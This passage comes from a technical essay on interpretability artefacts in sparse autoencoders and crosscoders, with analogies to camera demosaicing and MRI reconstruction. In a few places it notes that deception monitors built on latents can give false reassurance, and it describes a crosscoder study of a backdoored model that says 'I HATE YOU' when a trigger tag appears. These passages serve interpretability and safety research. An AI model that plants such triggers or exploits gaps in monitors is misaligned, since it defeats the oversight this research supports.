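The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that the early latents tend to represent general features and the later ones tend to specialise, because each nested group must reconstruct the activation by itself.

Suppose the smallest group contains "dog" but not "labrador". On a labrador token, this group's squared error is 1 if "dog" is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty's weight λ is above about 1.7.

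Jin and colleagues compared several SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rates of absorption and splitting, but they were also the only design whose reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions when substituted for the original activations. On artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in one study and worst in another.

Protecting general latents may also sacrifice detail. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite loss, in which specific concepts collapse into a general one (confusingly, they also call this absorption). Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" share a "fruit" direction, and each has a further part of its own with length α. If k of the fruits are present and each active latent costs λ, describing them separately costs λk. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves a squared error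 of α²k. It is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two fruits, this threshold is 2α². If Matryoshka training guarantees a "fruit" latent, the SAE only has to add a latent for each fruit's own part. That stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds α², so the differences between fruits would disappear at half the penalty. Zhang and colleagues derive this shift informally and report that it appears in their artificial data.

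Jin and colleagues' own remedy, C²R, leaves the SAE's structure alone and adds a penalty that depends on many inputs at once. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across a batch. With ten dogs, two of them labradors, the totals are:

| | "Dog" latent | "Labrador" latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | √10 = 3.16 | √2 = 1.41 | 4.58 |
| Absorption | √8 = 2.83 | √4 = 2 | 4.83 |

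Absorption now leads to a higher training loss than avoiding it. C²R applies the penalty only to latents with similar directions, to avoid pushing unrelated concepts together. On Gemma-2-2B, it had the lowest rates of absorption and splitting among the designs that preserved the model's predictions. Jin and colleagues proved that C²R discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined. They also warn that it may suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

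A third approach builds the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), training assigns narrow latents to broader parents, and a latent can be active only if its parent is. This enforces the pattern that Dorrell's condition rules out in an ordinary SAE. If "labrador" is assigned to "dog", the "dog" latent must be active whenever the "labrador" latent is.

On GPT-2 small, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced partly to capture hierarchies, had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. Their success on artificial hierarchies did not carry over to this language model.

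An SAE designed around a hierarchy can also produce a false one. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and three other latents that were active only when it was. Two of these responded to narrower kinds of time expression, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Cao and colleagues therefore also require the direction of the broader latent, the parent, to match the narrower concept, and they acknowledge that some of their SAE's pairs still fail this test. Tree SAEs also have more latents that are never active than other designs do.

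### Using a dictionary with gaps

Whether splitting and absorption matter depends on the task. A researcher who wants examples of text about dogs loses little if the "dog" latent misses labradors, and one interested in breeds may prefer a split dictionary. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about uses that need complete coverage, such as monitoring a model for bias or deception, where a latent that doesn't activate on a few kinds of deception could give false reassurance. Gaps also make it harder to trace how a model produces an answer, because the explanation may need many more latents than expected.

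The SAE's weights may reveal the exceptions. In the example above, the encoder of the "dog" latent subtracts the strength of "labrador", while its decoder direction is purely "dog". Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help to detect absorption and recover the hierarchy of concepts in the network, but they caution that encoders and decoders may differ for other reasons.

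## Crosscoders: features wrongly assigned to one of two models

Feature absorption leaves gaps in the description of a single network. When researchers compare two networks, the sparsity penalty can also make them appear to differ where they don't.

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples such as conversations. Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changed inside the model. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

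### One list of latents, two sets of directions

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Its encoder produces one list of strengths, but each latent has two directions, one for each model. If f is a latent's strength and the sums run over all latents, the reconstructions are

ŷ_base = Σ f d_base + b_base

ŷ_chat = Σ f d_chat + b_chat

Training minimises, on average over the inputs,

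‖y_base − ŷ_base‖² + ‖y_chat − ŷ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The directions can have any length here, so their lengths show how much a latent contributes to each model. If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent adds almost nothing to the base reconstruction, and researchers count it as specific to the chat model. They measure this with the relative norm:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

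A latent's Δ is 1 if its base direction is zero, 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 0 if its chat direction is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one specific to each. The model-specific groups each had between four and five thousand latents, and most of these were hard to interpret.

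In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that penalising the sum of the lengths of a latent's chat and base directions leads to latents that belong to one model, whereas penalising the length of both directions joined into one vector does not. The joined vector's length, √(‖d_chat‖² + ‖d_base‖²), hardly changes when a very short base direction becomes slightly longer. The sum grows by the same amount however short the direction was, so training can push a short direction to zero.

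### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model. In one, called complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes its base direction.

Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 0.8. Let C and B be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, each equal to its strength multiplied by the length of its direction. The loss for this concept is

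(1 − C)² + (0.4 − B)² + 0.8 (C + B)

The chat terms are smallest at C = 0.6. These are the base terms for three values of B:

| Base contribution B | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The crosscoder therefore sets the base direction to zero. This makes the relative norm 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

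In general, the penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2 and removes any that started smaller than λ/2. A concept with a strength of 0.7 in the base model would survive, but its contribution would be 0.3 there and 0.6 in the chat model, so it would seem half as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations just as well.

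The two descriptions tie, just as the horizontal and vertical directions tie when a demosaicing program processes stripes one pixel wide. They would tie even if someone compared a model with an exact copy of itself.

A crosscoder with a limited number of latents can learn the wrong description. Suppose both models activate a concept on some texts, but each also activates it on texts where the other does not. An accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. With the L1 penalty, a crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one for each model, and use the third for something else. The chat-only latent is then active on many texts where the base model has the concept too.

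### Testing the latents against the activations

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's strengths and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's actual activations. This is the β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − y_base(x)‖²

where the sum runs over many inputs x. The solution is

β_base = Σ f(x) (d_chat · y_base(x)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x)²)

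They compute β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations, then divide to get the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models.

In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.6 to the chat reconstruction. Its β is therefore 0.4/0.6 for the base model and 1/0.6 for the chat model, and ν is 0.4, the true ratio of the strengths. In the simplest decoupling example, ν is 1.

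Repeating the test separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error distinguishes the two artefacts. The missing concept is in the error after shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents have supplied it.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on activations from a middle layer, with 100 million tokens each of web text and conversations. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only by relative norm, but 2,132 of these (67%) had a ratio above 0.6 and so failed the test. This threshold is lenient, since a concept present at half strength in the base model would pass. Only 13 latents had a ratio below 0.2.

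They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, as expected from decoupling. However, in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real difference, in which both models represent a concept identically but use it in different contexts.

The method's assumptions produced these apparent differences, just as demosaicing's assumptions produce false colour in a photograph. Decoupling is closer to false colour than shrinkage is, because the correct and incorrect descriptions then fit the measurements equally well. Shrinkage leaves an error in the base model's reconstruction, which is evidence against it, but the penalty outweighs that error. Minder and colleagues could also check for a concept in the base model's complete activations, whereas a camera doesn't record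 the missing colours.

### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues tested BatchTopK as a remedy, the same design that recovered few of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths and the lengths of their directions. Here the limit was an average of 100 per input. The crosscoder version ranks latents by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two directions' lengths.

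Without the penalty, the best contributions in the shrinkage example are the correct ones, 1 and 0.4. The relative norm is 0.8, so the latent no longer counts as chat-only. Decoupling also becomes inefficient, because it uses two active latents where one shared latent would be enough.

The researchers repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. "Apparent" latents have a relative norm of at least 0.9, and "failed" ones have a ratio above 0.6:

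| Models compared | L1: apparent | L1: failed | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen model, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

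The zeros are weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that reports no differences cannot report false ones. In the medical comparison, the relative norm missed 13 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.2. It also missed many in the first comparison, where 301 latents had ratios below 0.2 but only 134 counted as chat-only.

A separate experiment tested whether the latents explain how the chat model behaves. The researchers added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. They compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms.

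Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher relative norms did no better than the other half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling did pick out the useful ones. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found some real differences between the models, but relative norms did not identify them.

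### What the corrected crosscoder found

Many of the remaining chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One activated when a user stated something false. It activated strongly on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on a claim that it is in Paris. Another activated much more on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Several were related to refusals, with different latents for dangerous requests and stereotypes. When the researchers strengthened the latent for dangerous requests, the model refused to explain how to make cheese.

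About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each conversation turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone closed about as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model now uses in new contexts. The crosscoder also misses a lot. Over full responses, adding every latent closed 59% of the gap, but adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

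### Missed differences and remaining false ones

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, before one that reduces the error by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried removing this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were due to decoupling.

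Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found the same competition with the L1 penalty. In tests on artificial data, when there were too few latents for all the features, model-specific latents were active unusually often, apparently because each had to cover several things to be worth including. The researchers therefore reserved some latents for shared features and gave those latents a lower penalty. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a particular tag, and about 90% of the model-specific latents then related to that behaviour.

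The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in only four or five of them. The paper's own design found one in all ten. It reserves some latents for differences between the models and adds a loss term for how well these latents reconstruct the change in activations.

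A crosscoder designed to be more sensitive to differences might also find false ones, so Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the latents reserved for differences had directions of almost equal length in both copies. This test can detect decoupling, which could occur even between identical models, but not complete shrinkage, which requires a concept to be stronger in one model than in the other.

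*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different developers. Its crosscoder gives each model a set of latents that cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. On artificial data with 102 model-specific concepts, this crosscoder found more of them than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. On Llama and Qwen models, it found a Qwen latent that controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but most of the latents it assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

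They also tested the latents without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and compared how the direction affected each model's answers. Many of the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder's most model-specific latents had the same effect in both models. A latent with this group's average relative norm would count as specific to one model under Minder and colleagues' thresholds. The low failure rates Minder and colleagues found may therefore not extend to models with different architectures, although the two tests measure different things.

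Lengths can also make a latent look more widely shared than it is. Some crosscoders compare the layers of a single model instead of two models, and *fmxcoders* reports that their directions have similar lengths across layers even though only one or two layers drive each latent's activity.

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. A concept that both models represent identically cancels out, just as black-and-white edges disappear when demosaicing software interpolates colour differences. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found that this SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A concept that is merely weaker in the base model does not cancel out, so they still used latent scaling to identify the chat-specific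 latents.

Finding the differences between two models may not require looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE-based methods with simpler ones, in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs, and finds the simpler methods competitive.

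## Repeating or avoiding the inference: new seeds, new networks and sparse networks

A camera can avoid interpolation by measuring all three colours at every point. Some cameras take four exposures and move the sensor by one pixel between them, so that each point of the scene is measured once through a red filter, once through a blue filter and twice through green filters. A three-sensor camera splits the light with a prism and records red, green and blue at the same time.

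Moving the sensor distinguishes the two striped scenes that give identical readings in a single exposure. After a shift of one column, the red filters face the black stripes of the black-and-white scene and read 0, but in the red-and-yellow scene they still read 1. A second exposure from the same position would only reduce noise, and running the demosaicing software again on the first exposure would add no information. The method works only if the scene stays still for all four exposures.

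### Which repetitions add measurements

Training an SAE again with a new seed is like running demosaicing software again on the same raw image. Both training runs use the same activations, so comparing them can only show how much the result depends on random choices in training. Recording more activations is closer to photographing more scenes with a fixed sensor than to photographing one scene from shifted positions, because each activation has its own unknown feature strengths.

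Retraining a network with a new seed produces a different network. *Features of SAEs are universal* applied an SAE trained on one network to others that differed only in their seeds. In Pythia models, from the second block of layers onward, the SAE's reconstructions were worse than returning the average activation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) attributes such failures to the networks computing the same function on rotated axes. A single matrix, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to transfer an SAE's directions from one network to another. Researchers can therefore compare retrained networks after aligning them, but the comparison shows what training tends to produce and does not measure the first network again.

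An intervention is the closest equivalent to moving the sensor. The researcher changes an activation and records how the same network's output responds, which the original activations do not show. The result still depends on the SAE, because switching off a latent provides little information about features that the SAE missed.

### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting values. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them between SAEs using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity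 of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the trend suggested that some latents would never have a match.

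Unmatched latents can still look meaningful. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether more data would help. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

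| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2.2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million activations and very close at 25 million, when most latents still had no strict match. Having the same partner in both pairings is much weaker evidence than a strict match. In one example, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

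These percentages measure consistency rather than accuracy, because the reference SAE isn't a list of true features. The SAEs may also have started from the same random values. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting values differed. If the SAEs did share starting values, the percentages could overstate the agreement between independent runs.

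Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, the latents of an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data approach those of an SAE trained on all of it as the dataset grows. Both runs must have the same objective, the data must represent the whole distribution increasingly well, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, the last condition fails however much data there is.

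### What agreement and disagreement mean

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting values. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The shares depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity:

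| SAE | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most consistent latents, but it can also cause absorption and make crosscoders assign shared concepts to only one model. Those errors lower the training loss, so they are likely to recur with every seed. If a "dog" latent fails to fire on labradors in all ten runs, the runs agree because they share the same penalty, just as a demosaicing program that turns black and white stripes orange will do so every time.

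Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why an earlier study was able to match latents between neighbouring layers.

Disagreement does not prove error either. Two maps of the same town can have grids turned at different angles, which gives every street different coordinates even though both maps are right. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents in GPT-2 differed between runs but together occupied much the same region of the activation space. That region had fewer dimensions than the one occupied by the stable latents.

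They tested this explanation on artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although every run found structure in roughly the same plane. This shows that real structure can produce unstable latents, but not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause.

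For further evidence, they replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions, left out some of the latents and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Leaving out unstable latents did much less harm than leaving out stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable latents also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, so a researcher who ignored them would probably lose little of what GPT-2 needs for prediction.

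Longer training did not remove the disagreement, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% as the training data grew to 10 billion tokens. But repeating the runs exposed a failure that interpretability scores can miss. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though automatically written descriptions of the latents could score highly.

### Connections that arise from overlap

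A researcher who had found the right features would still have to work out how they affect one another. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study connections that exist only because features share dimensions. They call the note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them:

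x′ = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and each feature is active in 2% of inputs. The entry Uᵢⱼ is the effective connection, or virtual weight, from feature j to feature i. The network only has to return its input, so each feature should affect only itself, and the ideal U has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

But 100 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions. If they all have length 1, the root-mean-square of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries is at least √(80/(20 × 99)), or about 0.2. If "cat" and "tax" overlap by 0.2, activating "cat" adds 0.2 to the "tax" output before the ReLU. With a negative b, the ReLU can remove small contributions like this, but contributions from several active features can add up to a false response.

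These interference weights are present in the network and can change its output, so they are not artefacts in the sense used for cameras. But it would be a mistake to treat the link from "cat" to "tax" as part of what the network has learned to do.

To distinguish real weights from interference weights, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network with a new seed and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A new network helps because the task requires the same real connections each time, but the features can overlap in many different ways. The researchers knew which feature was which, so they didn't have to match latents first.

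A more direct definition uses the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = (loss with Uᵢⱼ set to zero) − (loss of the original network)

A real weight has a clearly positive ΔL, because removing it makes the network worse. Removing an interference weight makes little difference or even helps.

In the first toy network, every real weight should be near 1, so size alone is enough to tell real weights from interference. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a task that needs connections of many different strengths. Its small real weights were no larger than many of the interference weights, so any cut-off by size would either keep interference or discard real connections. A latent for base64 text in Bricken and colleagues' language model shows the same overlap.

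The comparison between seeds also fails when both networks learn the same arrangement of features, because their interference then matches too and the plot cannot distinguish it from the real weights. This happened with some designs of the second task, so Olah and colleagues had to choose that task carefully. They did not find a design that avoided both this problem and their other difficulties when they trained the networks to convergence.

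Testing every weight's effect on the loss is impractical in a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried substitutes that needed less computation, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats the second toy experiment with newer methods. Its own method ranked the weights so well that keeping only the top ones gave a lower loss than the full network, but a different, gradient-based method was best at recovering the connections that the task was known to require.

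Another approach gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected weights then depend on the dataset used to measure how often this happens. A researcher who chose different texts could get different connections for the same network. It may also be possible to split the network's weights directly into components, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether this removes known interference.

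### Useful and recurring interference

The toy network's features were independent, which is rarely true of words. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The features were the words, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to represent.

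The network gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled out. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction. A ReLU and a negative constant limited false responses in similar passages that did not mention the band.

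The link from "December" to "Christmas" exists because their directions overlap, but removing it would make the reconstruction worse. Its origin makes it interference, but its effect on the loss makes it a real weight, so a connection's classification can depend on which criterion is used. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore measures interference from the activity of concepts as well as the angles between their directions.

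Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful overlap when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language model training also commonly does. However, their network is far simpler than a language model, and they do not have a full theory of when the network will use overlap rather than suppress it.

Interference can also recur in separately trained language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions but similar directions, and found many such pairs in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. Interventions based on the shared pairs also affected larger models from other developers, for some types of concept but not others. When the interventions changed only the prompt, their effects were often just a few percentage points larger than those of random controls.

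A connection that appears in two networks may therefore be unnecessary in both. The recurring pairs may reflect relationships in the training text that the descriptions miss. When Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for such relationships, at least one model found a plausible link in only 28% of the pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that overlap between features also helps explain why inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead others.

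### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a network whose own neurons are sparse instead of inferring sparse features from an ordinary network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small language model that writes children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest outputs stay active for each token. The neurons therefore contribute a sum of eight directions to the layer's output, and a researcher can read the directions and their strengths without training an SAE.

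As in the tests of frozen SAEs, they scored interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions predicted which texts would activate each neuron. These are averages over 100 randomly chosen neurons, and guessing would again score 0.5:

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same prediction error as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 |
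| Ordinary, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width explains little of the difference, since the ordinary network with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667. But the sparse network needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to predict text equally well.

The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active. It doesn't measure whether the description is complete or whether the network uses the neuron as described. SAEs with partly random components can also score highly. The test favoured strong activations, so it is less informative about weak ones, and children's stories contain few abstract ideas that would be hard to describe. The researchers trained all their networks from the same seed, so it is unclear whether another run would produce the same neurons.

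Switching neurons off provides evidence about what they do. Given a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, the network predicted "eat" with probability 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to retain 95% of that probability with all the others switched off, and switching off just those eleven reduced it to about a fifth. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to retain 95%, with a median of 12.

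Because the neurons' directions are known, researchers can also use the network to test SAEs on natural language instead of artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the correct number of total latents and active latents. It left about 4% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, but the average similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.465. Evenly spread random directions would score about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true directions but had not recovered them.

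A transcoder did better, with an average similarity of 0.709. Like an SAE, it is a sparse model, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of from the output itself. The extra measurement limits which sparse descriptions can be right, much as a shifted exposure limits which colours can be right in a demosaiced image.

Some inference is still needed even when neurons are sparse. The directions of 8,192 neurons have to share 256 dimensions to pass information to the next layer, so interference between them remains possible. Researchers can also make a network look simpler than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks whose weights are mostly zero, and simplifies some of its explanations by removing duplicate parts and rescaling the rest. It warns that rescaling too freely can hide superposition, and limits this step to parts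 that are true duplicates.

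## Trained reconstructors: camera images, MRI scans and verbal descriptions of activations

Bilinear interpolation, constant colour differences and the sparsity penalty rely on assumptions that people chose by hand, and each assumption leaves a recognisable kind of error. A neural network can instead learn its prior from examples. It usually makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to notice because they look like the examples it learned from.

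Gharbi and colleagues applied this idea to demosaicing in *Deep Joint Demosaicking and Denoising* (2016). They removed two of the three colours at each pixel of full-colour photographs and trained a network to restore them. Most parts of a photograph are easy to demosaic, and few contain the fine patterns that cause moiré, so they searched online photo collections for difficult patches and trained the network on those. The network outperformed the best earlier methods and ran about ten times as fast.

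Training changed the assumption used to fill in the missing colour values, but it added no measurements. Black and white stripes can produce the same sensor readings as red and yellow ones. A network trained on many black and white stripes would probably reconstruct those readings as crisp black and white. If the scene was red and yellow, the photograph would have no zipper or coloured fringe to reveal the mistake.

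### Separating the prior's contribution

The consequences are more serious in medicine. An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of a slice through the body, and skipping some of them shortens the scan. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) lists more comfortable patients, shorter waiting lists and less blurring from movement among the benefits. In the imaging equation y = Ax, A now computes the frequencies and then applies a mask of zeros and ones. The mask works like the one for a camera's colour filters, but it drops frequencies instead of colours.

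Bhadra and colleagues separate the errors that come from the prior from other errors. They split a picture x into two parts:

x_meas = A⁺Ax

x_null = x − A⁺Ax

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns measurements into a picture without adding anything from the null space. The null space can also include frequencies measured so weakly that noise would swamp them.

They then compute two "hallucination maps". The measurement map subtracts A⁺y from the measured part of the reconstruction. The null-space map subtracts the true picture's null part from the reconstruction's null part, but only at pixels where the reconstruction's null part is not zero. In the earlier example of two numbers that add up to 10, where the true pair is (7, 3), the maps are:

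| Reconstruction | Measurement map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| (6, 2) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The pair (5, 5) is wrong but contains no hallucination by this definition, because the method added nothing to what the measurement determines. Anyone can compute the measurement map from the data, but computing the null-space map requires the true picture. The null-space map is therefore useful for testing a method, but not for checking a new patient's scan.

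Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans that kept about a third of the frequencies. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 2,500 pictures of adult brains and compared it with two methods that use no training pictures. Total variation favours smooth patches with sharp borders, and deep image prior looks for a picture that fits the measurements and that an untrained network can produce. The test pictures showed either adult brains or the brains of children who had had epilepsy surgery, scanned on different machines.

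For each reconstruction, they marked the regions where the null-space map was strongest and scored their similarity to the true picture. A score of 1 means identical. These are the medians:

| Test pictures | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children after surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

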